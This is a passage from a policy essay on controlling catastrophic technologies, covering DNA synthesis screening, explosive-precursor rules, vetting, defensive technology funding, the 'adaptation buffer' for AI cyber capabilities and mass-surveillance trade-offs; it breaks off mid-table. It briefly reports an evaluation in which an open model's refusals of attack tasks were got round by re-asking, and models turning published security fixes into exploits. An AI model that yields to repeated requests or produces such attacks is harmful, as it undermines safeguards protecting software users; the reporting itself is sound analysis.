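The American government first issued guidance on screening in 2010, as voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 it made screening a condition of federal research funding, but it let suppliers vouch for themselves. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the details. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that also works on biological threats.)

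When the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will check the screening tools and send test orders to see whether the screening works. A violation can end a laboratory's funding at once and bar it from federal money for up to five years.

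The new checks are a clear improvement on self-certification, but the policy does not bind privately funded companies and individuals. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do. A later president could also rewrite the policy. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the private market, and large American synthesis companies have endorsed such legislation.

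In June 2026 scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). ChinaTalk reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also support the idea. They have an interest in it, because the burden would fall mainly on DNA companies rather than AI developers. The proposal may still be right, but their interest is a reason not to treat screening as a substitute for controls on AI models.

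Screening is still voluntary in the European Union, so a laboratory there may buy from a supplier that does not screen orders. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would change this. Companies would have to screen and report orders for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). They would also have to verify who their customers are and why they need the product (IQVIA, *The EU's Biotech Act proposal*, 2026). The Commission argues in the proposal that differing or absent national rules raise costs and weaken prevention.

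In October 2024 the UK government published voluntary guidance for everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in Britain. By August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would require screening, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

None of these governments can close the gap alone, because customers can order from abroad. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges states to keep weapons materials from non-state groups, but it does not mention DNA orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that commercial pressure may achieve more than diplomacy. If the United States made screening a condition of selling there, foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to adopt it. This would have little effect on suppliers that sell only within their own region.

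### A service instead of a machine

A laboratory that owns a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA without ordering it. Bostrom therefore proposes replacing open sales of these machines with a small number of closely monitored providers that make DNA as a service. A provider can check every sequence, whereas a manufacturer checks its customer only once, when it sells the machine. Inspectors could also watch ten companies far more closely than 10,000 laboratories.

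The proposal would strengthen a weak chokepoint but place some burdens on researchers. They would have to wait for deliveries, which matters most during an outbreak, and show valuable designs to an outside company. With few competitors, the providers could also raise their prices. A government could limit that by regulating prices, as many do for electricity networks, but it would then have to decide how much spending on security the price should cover.

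The new American policy is a compromise that lets federally funded laboratories keep buying the machines but requires each machine to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that the standards institute has verified. In effect, jobs on these laboratories' machines will have to pass the same sequence check as commercial orders.

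This keeps most of the convenience, but it relies on a lock inside a machine that the customer owns. Bostrom's version avoids this weakness because the equipment stays with the provider. Joshua and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. Until independent testers have tried hard to break the locks, it would be prudent to limit the most capable machines to providers and closely inspected laboratories.

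### What controls on explosive chemicals have achieved

Nobody can say how well DNA screening would work against an attempt at mass murder, because no known attempt has tested it. Many such attempts have tested controls on explosive precursors, the chemicals used to make homemade bombs. The EU's first rules took effect in 2014, and a stricter regulation replaced them in February 2021. Members of the public may not buy or keep certain chemicals above set concentrations, although governments may license some purchases. Sellers must check a professional customer's identity, trade and intended use. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, and businesses must report significant losses and thefts just as quickly.

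When the Commission evaluated the first rules in 2018, it found that they had made the chemicals harder to obtain and led sellers to report more suspicious purchases. But the rules differed between countries, many sellers did not know about them, and terrorists continued to make bombs from the same chemicals. While the rules were in force, bombers killed 32 people in Brussels in 2016 and 22 in Manchester in 2017. The stricter regulation was meant to fix these faults. Attack counts do not show how many plots the controls prevented, because someone who gives up after failing to buy a chemical rarely appears in any record.

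Reports of suspicious purchases help only if someone investigates them. In 2011, a US chemical supplier reported an order from a student in Texas, and a freight company separately raised the alarm. The FBI investigated, found his plans for attacks and arrested him. In Norway, customs officers passed Anders Breivik's name to the security service in December 2010 because of a small purchase of chemicals from abroad. Nobody followed it up before he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and shot dead 69 others in 2011, though an official inquiry did not conclude that doing so would have stopped him. A DNA company's report could also go unread if nobody has the job of reading it, so governments need to staff the receiving office before they require the reports.

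From 2007, the United States also required high-risk chemical sites to have security plans to keep dangerous chemicals from being stolen. The programme covered about 3,200 sites by the time Congress let it lapse on 28 July 2023. Two years later, Congress had not renewed it. Until the lapse, inspectors made about 160 visits a month, and more than a third of inspections found at least one gap in security. The programme also checked about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watch list. All of this stopped, and the agency in charge could offer only voluntary help.

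Some companies probably kept their safeguards, but the government lost the power to find out which, so the effect of the lapse is hard to measure. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three years without an attack would rule out only yearly risks above about 63 per cent. A homemade bomb exploded at a California fertility clinic in May 2025, and prosecutors said another man had shipped chemicals to the bomber. The programme would probably not have prevented this, because it protected large sites from theft and did not control small sales.

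The record suggests that controls on common chemicals delay careless attackers and expose some of them, but do not stop determined ones. Such controls are well worth having against bombs that kill dozens of people, but a control that failed as often against an engineered pandemic would leave most of the danger in place.

### Vetting the people who already have access

Personnel vetting, which means checking people before and during sensitive work, is meant to guard against insiders, who can misuse dangerous material without buying it from a supplier. In the United States, the FBI must clear anyone who handles the pathogens and toxins on a federal list, and it repeats the check at least every three years. Since 2012, institutions that hold the most dangerous of these have also had to assess whether staff are suitable and keep monitoring them.

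People with access need repeated checks because they can change after they are cleared. Each year from 1975 to 1990, the American armed forces disqualified 3 to 5 per cent of the people they had cleared for nuclear weapons work, for reasons such as drug use and psychological problems. A check can also fail because nobody reads the file. In 2011 an expert panel reviewed the records of the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. It found that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from his security clearance if the people responsible had examined it.

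Vetting works best when few people are capable of causing a catastrophe. Suppose one of 10,000 specialists would carry out an attack, and a check catches half of such people but wrongly rejects 1 per cent of everyone else. The check would halve the chance of an attack and reject about 100 innocent specialists. If a million people had the same capability and the proportion of attackers were the same, the check would miss about 50 of the 100 attackers, so an attack would remain almost certain. It would also reject nearly 10,000 innocent people.

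The innocent people in this example could lose their careers, and broad criteria would add to the harm. A rule that excluded anyone who had sought psychiatric help might discourage scientists from seeking it. Institutions can reduce the harm by temporarily moving someone to other work while they investigate a concern, and by allowing appeals.

### The cost to legitimate users

Controls can slow the research that would produce defences. In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues studied American research on anthrax and Ebola after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. They found that each published paper cost two to five times as much research money as before. Some of the increase may instead reflect the new funding that followed the anthrax letters, which also paid for buildings and inexperienced teams.

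DNA screening should cost much less, because most orders pass automatically. RAND Europe estimated the effects of three policies over ten years, including the value of research that screening would delay, change or drive abroad. It estimated a net benefit of €193 million a year for voluntary guidance, about €1.1 billion for a condition on EU research funding, and about €4.6 billion for a law that applies to everyone. The law has the largest benefit in the model because near-universal screening leaves attackers few suppliers that don't screen. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent, and adds that free screening software has made compliance much cheaper.

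RAND Europe estimates that a law requiring screening would bring €6 in benefits for every €1 spent, so it would still break even if the benefits were a sixth of the estimate. But expert estimates of the chance that research causes a pandemic have differed by a factor of more than a million, far more than that margin allows for. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening, also helped pay for the study. The cost estimates are more reliable than the benefit estimates because companies already screen and know what it costs. They suggest that screening is cheap enough to justify even if the danger is very uncertain.

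### When the ingredients are everywhere

The main objection to all these controls is that they stop working as technology spreads. Substitutes appear, machines get cheaper, and laboratories discover what others have kept secret. Bostrom accepts this and regards censorship as at best a stopgap.

He replies that controls can still help in a technology's first few years, while only specialists can use it. If 500 specialists had the capability, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 2.5 per cent. Vetting that halved each person's chance would cut this to about 1.2 per cent. If the technique then spread to 500,000 people with the same motives, the expected rate would be five catastrophes a year, and halving it would hardly help.

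Early controls are therefore most useful if someone uses the time they provide to prepare a defence that will still work after the technique has spread. They can do harm if officials keep relying on them after the chokepoint has gone. An institution can guard against this by checking each year how many suppliers there are, what the item costs and whether anyone has found a substitute. Joshua and colleagues, for example, remain optimistic about DNA screening but say they would give it lower priority if technical changes made it less effective than they had hoped.

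## Delaying spread and preparing defences

Institutions can use the time that early controls provide to favour protective technologies. In 2002 Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which says that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural hazards or other technologies. The principle could work even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of inventions would still matter. If vaccines had come before long sea voyages, for example, the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that European ships brought.

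### Choosing what to speed up

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) develops the principle into advice for governments, companies and research funders. It recommends advancing three kinds of technology, which Sandberg, a co-author, illustrates in a later chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, like the locks that American engineers added to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. A defensive technology limits the harm without changing the dangerous technology, and a substitute, such as solar power, provides the same benefit with less risk. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the approach but kept these three kinds.

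Sandberg expects speeding up protective technologies to be easier than slowing down dangerous ones. Bans tend to fail when many people want a technology and can develop it in small, cheap workplaces that are hard to monitor. Researchers also resist cuts to their field but welcome new money. The unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage when funding defence, because a good project needs only one funder to see its value. If 20 funders each independently have a 20 per cent chance of recognising a good project, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will.

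In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a political programme he called "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration. He was replying to people who want all technology to advance as fast as possible. He shares much of their optimism, but he wants to favour inventions, such as secure software and better ways to clean indoor air, that help people protect themselves without a powerful central authority. Bostrom is more willing than Buterin to consider strong policing and global government.

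Critics object that nobody can reliably tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. Sandberg gives two examples of misjudgement. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber.

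Publishing a security fix can help attackers if users have not yet received the update. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a freely available Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The model did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

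Sandberg concedes that such judgements are often unreliable, but thinks some are easy. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, people could tell it would be more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Judgement is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. His clearest example of a defence is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which may one day break nearly all the codes now in use.

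The objection is therefore strongest against general-purpose tools. An institution can ask what new abilities a technology would give an attacker. Masks would give him almost none, so the institution can stockpile them. How much a program that finds software flaws would help him depends on how many flaws there are and how hard attackers and defenders look for them.

### When both sides invest more

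Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens if attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. In their model of software security, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, and the defender closes every flaw he finds. On average, the attacker is left with

*usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N*

When an attacker and a defender both put more effort into finding a system's flaws, the extra effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose the system has 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, the attacker can use nine, because the defender has probably found only one of the same flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 90, the attacker can again use only nine, and if both find all 100, the attacker can use none.

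Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate troops at a gap in the defender's line. As the armies grow, the defender can cover the whole border and has the advantage wherever the forces are equal. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may also hold for defence against drone swarms, but probably not for missile defence.

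The software model leaves out some things that matter in practice. Programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. Even after defenders find a flaw, it stays open until users install the repair. But if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders.

A single flaw may be enough for a catastrophic attack, so the average level of security is the wrong measure. If attacker and defender each independently find 99 of a system's 100 flaws, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of having found the one the defender missed. Better flaw-finding tools could therefore greatly reduce ordinary computer crime and still leave a power grid vulnerable to a determined group. Operators of such systems also need to limit how much damage an intruder can do from any single point.

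Garfinkel and Dafoe mention biological weapons but do not model them. Their reasoning suggests that defenders should prefer measures that cover many threats at once. A country that develops vaccines one virus at a time will always leave some viruses uncovered, and an attacker can choose one of those. Good masks and clean indoor air protect against nearly anything that spreads through the air, including a virus nobody has seen before.

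*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attack and defence. This is a good objection to people who doubt that the balance changes much because the rate of these deaths shows no clear long-run trend. A weapon that made attack much easier might frighten states into keeping the peace, and deaths would fall. The paper does accept that the lack of a trend hints at some stability.

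### The adaptation buffer

The time available for defence depends on how fast a capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed in 2025 that governments treat the delay before the best models' capabilities reach widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

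Toner argues against the idea of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. She distinguishes policies aimed at frontier models, the most advanced at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, so governments can keep track of them. But once someone achieves a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

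Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even real nuclear controls, which could rely on a physical bottleneck, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

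Toner supports temporary limits on access because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier. She admits the strategy could fail if AI advances very fast, if several new threats arrive together, or if somebody finds a way to make already public models much more dangerous. She does not apply it to the danger of AI systems escaping human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

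### How long the buffer lasts

Researchers usually measure the buffer by comparing open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which developers run on their own computers. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that, on an index combining many tests, the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

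The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on computer attacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and V4-Pro five. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, and V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was released.

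The newest figure is slightly longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its index of cyber skills, six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so this does not show that the gap has grown since July. *How far behind are open models?* also argues that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests that developers cannot prepare for. If so, a measured lag of four months might be closer to eight.

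Open models give attackers advantages besides capability. AISI found that V4-Pro occasionally refused to carry out a task, but asking again a few times got round this. Open models are also cheaper, so an attacker can afford more attempts. One run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The simulated networks had no active defenders, though, so AISI's results do not show how well the models would attack a well-protected company.

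What a buffer is worth depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose they repair half of the remaining exposed systems every 60 days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is

*(1/2)^(t/60)*

A four-month buffer leaves a quarter of the systems exposed when the capability becomes public. A buffer of six and a half months leaves about a tenth, and defenders would need 13 months to bring the share down to 1 per cent. If they spend the first month of a four-month buffer writing the repair, 35 per cent of systems are still exposed at the end. The last systems may also be the hardest to repair, because hospitals and water companies often run old equipment that they cannot easily switch off.

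Four months is far too short for most physical defences. Covid-19 vaccines were developed in record time, but the first approval of a fully tested vaccine in a Western country still came almost 11 months after the genome was released. Making and distributing enough doses for the world took much longer. A large power transformer can take two years or more to deliver, so a grid operator who orders spares when a dangerous model appears may not get them until long after the model has spread.

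Governments therefore have to start work on vaccines, protective equipment and spare parts before anyone has demonstrated the threat. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to that point. The laboratory trial with novices has since left the question open. Waiting for a clear answer would leave less time to build these defences, most of which would be useful in a natural pandemic anyway.

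### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can create a buffer deliberately by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months. In 2026 the leading companies began giving some capabilities to defenders first.

In April, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It chose about a dozen partners to receive access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Mozilla said that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found.

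These results suggest the head start was useful, but most of them come from the company that built the model. Anthropic said at the launch that developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws it had found. That is unsurprising for recent discoveries, since somebody has to check each report, then write and test a repair. But it means the number of flaws found is a poor measure of success, and the share of affected systems that have installed a repair would be a better one.

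OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. It began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and promised ordinary subscribers access within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about computer attacks, and only a small group of testers that OpenAI chose can use the full capability. The company plans to widen access to that capability through its Daybreak programme. Restricting functions lets the public use the rest of the model, but it relies on safeguards that people may learn to get round. OpenAI claims that Astra leads the field in cybersecurity, but this is little evidence of how much its testers have repaired.

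Private companies are choosing the recipients, although the choice is a matter of public safety. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. A company has reason to favour its customers and large firms in its own country, and it may never have heard of a small water utility abroad. A public body could set the criteria instead, such as how many people depend on an organisation's systems and how quickly it can repair them.

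A longer list also increases the risk that the model will leak or be misused. If each of 50 recipients has a 1 per cent chance of letting this happen during the buffer, the chance that at least one does is 39 per cent. With 500 recipients it is more than 99 per cent. Bloomberg reported in April that a few outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said it was investigating. The shortest useful list would contain the organisations whose repairs reach the most people, such as the makers of operating systems and browsers.

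Defenders who are not on a list can still use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The AI risk specialist Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both views are plausible, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers and most hospitals do not.

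### From use to harm to impact

Once a capability has spread, defenders can still interrupt the path from its use to its worst effects. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, which means changing society to reduce the harm from a capability without limiting who has it. They divide the path into use, initial harm and impact, and match a type of intervention to each. The table applies their scheme to an attack on a power grid, using measures they suggest.

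| Point on the path | What happens | One intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A group uses AI to attack the grid's computers | Avoidance: countries agree to trace and prosecute such attackers |
| Initial harm | Part of the grid fails | Defence: operators use AI to find and repair flaws first |
| Impact | People die because hospitals lose power | Remedy: hospitals keep backup generators |

The scheme helps planners see what they have neglected. A government that spends heavily on computer security, for instance, might discover that nobody has practised restarting the grid. Some defences help whatever the cause of the disruption. A hospital's generator works in any power cut, even if nobody has identified the attacker.

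Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as an aid to thinking and do not claim that any particular measure works. They want governments to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and checking whether they helped. This takes time, and they note that countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood.

Remedies are also much weaker for some threats than for others. A company can restore stolen data from a copy, and an insurer can pay for a damaged transformer, but nobody can compensate the dead. An engineered epidemic can keep spreading while officials work on a remedy. For such threats, institutions have reason to spend more on earlier points of intervention and to treat measures that slow the spread as urgent.

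### Several layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg explain how to calculate the combined effect of several defences. They distinguish three layers: prevention, which keeps a catastrophe from starting; response, which keeps it from becoming global; and resilience, which keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. They treat resilience as the last layer, whereas Wildavsky relied on it as a general strategy.

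The worst outcome happens only if all three layers fail, so its probability is the product of their failure rates. If each layer fails one time in ten, one event in 1,000 leads to the worst outcome. Halving any layer's failure rate halves the total risk, so the next dollar should go to the layer whose failure rate is cheapest to halve. This is often a neglected layer, because its easy improvements are still available.

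As with the redundant safeguards of a single organisation, this figure holds only if the failures are independent. An attack that gets past prevention is probably unusually well planned, which makes it harder for the other layers to handle too. If response and resilience each fail half the time against such attacks, one event in 40 gets through. An epidemic can also sicken the people who run the later layers. If the staff of each layer relax because they trust the others, all three may be weak at once.

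Planners can reduce these links by building layers that depend on different things. A vaccine programme needs scientists to identify the virus, factories to make the doses and staff to give the injections. A household that already has good masks needs none of these in the first weeks of an outbreak.

### Paying for shared defences

Markets supply too little of this protection because most of its benefits go to people who do not pay for it. Suppose that cleaning the air in an office costs a company $10,000 a year, saves it $6,000 in sick leave, and prevents $20,000 worth of illness among the workers' families and other people they meet. The total benefit would be $26,000, but the company would lose $4,000, so it does not buy the equipment. The problem is worse for vaccines against hypothetical diseases, which have no customers until an outbreak begins.

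Free software that many companies use can also be underfunded, because each company can use it without contributing. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption program that much of the internet relied on. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Large technology companies pledged several million dollars to support such projects only after the flaw was discovered.

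Nielsen thinks the main gap in both Bostrom's principle and Buterin's programme is that neither explains how to make protection profitable. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they do to others, including harm from open models they have released. The tax would be hard to set, since the same models may bring large benefits to people who do not pay for them, and the worst harms are still in the future. It would also discourage companies from causing harm, but it might not produce defences unless the government spent the revenue on them.

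Governments can create a market for defences by promising to buy them. In 2004 the United States set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for medicines and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attack. The purchases included about 20 million doses of a safer smallpox vaccine, which also works against mpox, a related disease. But nearly all of those doses had expired by the time mpox began to spread in the country in 2022. The national stockpile had only a few thousand usable doses left, although the manufacturer was holding more in Denmark.

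Donors made a different kind of promise in 2009, when they committed $1.5 billion to top up the price paid for pneumococcal vaccines supplied to poor countries. More than 150 million children have since received them. The vaccines were already close to completion, so this is better evidence that a promise can expand production than that it can lead to an invention. It is also easier to promise a price for a vaccine against a known disease than for protection against an unknown one.

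Funders can pay in advance for research that has no obvious customer. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and foundations set up in 2017, pays companies to develop vaccines before an outbreak makes them profitable. It was one of the first funders of Covid-19 vaccines. Sponsors can offer prizes instead when they can measure success but do not know who will achieve it. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that repair software. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43. Buterin favours rewarding projects after they have proved useful. Funders then do not have to guess which projects will succeed, but inventors have to find other money in the meantime.

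Most of these arrangements pay for something new, but shared defences also need money for routine upkeep. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to defenders, it offered them up to $100 million in credits to use its models and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software. The credits help people find flaws, but volunteers who maintain a program also need money to fix those flaws. A government that pays for a vaccine stockpile also has to budget for replacing expired doses.

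## Detecting attackers while limiting the power to watch

Some attackers may be ready before the vaccines and software repairs that would stop them. Threatening punishment, the usual way to restrain such people, works if they expect to lose more by being caught than they gain from the crime. The threat of prison does not deter somebody who plans to die in the attack. Bostrom therefore considers deterrence inadequate against sufficiently destructive technologies, even if the police caught every culprit, because the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves, would go ahead anyway.

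The threat of punishment can still deter accomplices and careless suppliers. But a lone attacker who uses common materials needs neither, and Bostrom sees no general defence against such an attacker except preventive policing, which stops people before they act. Vetting and chokepoints protect against particular weapons, while preventive policing could also work against an unforeseen weapon if officers can see people preparing to use it.

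Whether the police can discover a plot before an attack depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and how much they resemble legal activities. Suppose the police have a 1 per cent chance of discovering a plot on each day of preparation. They would discover 97 per cent of plots that take a year, but only about 1 per cent of those that take an afternoon. To stop the quick plots, they would have to watch nearly everyone nearly all the time.

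### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines such watching in a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's 18th-century design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software classifies the wearer's actions and any nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the video and can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

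People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. People and machines monitor the officers for abuse. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymous clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how such a system could be used.

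He does not estimate what the system would cost today. He says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the world could watch everyone for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. For today's 8.3 billion people, that comes to about $1.16 trillion, or 0.9 per cent of a world GDP of roughly $125 trillion. Adjusting the $140 for American inflation since 2019 raises the share to about 1.2 per cent. The share would be much larger in poor countries. Where GDP is $700 per person, the tags would cost a fifth of it.

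Bostrom thinks a system at that price might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. That assumes it works as advertised, which nobody has shown. He does not endorse building it or judge whether the benefits outweigh the downsides, most of which he sets aside as already well known. Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias that anyone who looks for new advantages of stronger government should look equally hard for new disadvantages.

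### Eight million false alarms

One disadvantage of screening everyone is that even a very accurate detector will flag mostly innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is an attacker, and that a detector flags 99 per cent of attackers and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 attackers and about 8 million innocent people.

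This detector would flag about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker, so only about one in 1,000 flagged people would be an attacker. Bostrom imagines that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that ratio, the detector could flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

These figures are for a single check of each person, but the tags would operate continuously. If the detector checked everyone once a day, with independent errors, an innocent person would have a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Reviewing the 8 million daily alarms at ten minutes each would occupy about 170,000 officers on eight-hour shifts. That is affordable, and a question over the radio does far less harm than an arrest. But officers who see 1,000 innocent people for every attacker may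 stop taking alarms seriously.

The detector would also miss 80 attackers, and one would be enough if the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions.

The ratio is far better if the police watch only people who do something rare that an attack requires. Suppose 2 million people a year do it, including all 8,000 attackers, and the detector is just as accurate.

| | Watching everyone | Watching people who do the rare act |
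|---|---|---|
| People watched | 8 billion | 2 million |
| Attackers flagged | 7,920 | 7,920 |
| Innocent people flagged | 8 million | About 2,000 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an attacker | 0.1 per cent | 80 per cent |

Few of the people willing to attack would try in any one year. If only eight did, police worldwide would have to investigate about 2,000 false alarms, which is still manageable.

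The detector would probably be less accurate in this group, because a scientist with a good reason to order a dangerous material looks much like an attacker who orders it. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the group's innocent people, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms, and one flagged person in 14 would be an attacker, which is still far better than one in 1,000. More seriously, attackers may find another method. If half of them could avoid the rare act, the police would miss more than 4,000. Narrow watching therefore works only for weapons that require something unusual, which "easy nukes" would not.

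### What bulk telephone records achieved

The United States has tried a limited form of watching nearly everyone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. In *Statement of David Medine*, Medine (2014) explained to Congress how the programme worked, as chair of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

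The records listed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find reasonable grounds to suspect that it was linked to terrorism. The analysts could then retrieve every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and a third round of contacts beyond that. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach about a million numbers.

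The board, which had access to secret documents, could not find "a single instance" of a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014). The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme was illegal, though the two dissenters supported ten of its 12 recommendations, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*.

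Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, in which telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to a suspect. The new programme cost about $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA shut it down in 2019.

This is strong evidence against collecting everyone's call records, but weaker evidence against preventive policing in general. Call records show whom a person knows but not what he is building. A system that could watch what people do with their hands might do better, though it would also intrude far more.

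Another American programme, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, starts from chosen targets. It allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this information. WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* reports that officials also credit the programme with contributing to the killing of al-Qaeda's leader in 2022. These claims come from people who want to keep the power, and the public can't check most of them. But they are plausible, because a search that starts from suspects has far fewer innocent people to sort through.

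### Narrower ways of watching

Governments could adopt several designs that reveal much less than Bostrom's tags. They differ in what they reveal, who sees it, and who can detect abuse.

| Design | What is seen | By whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
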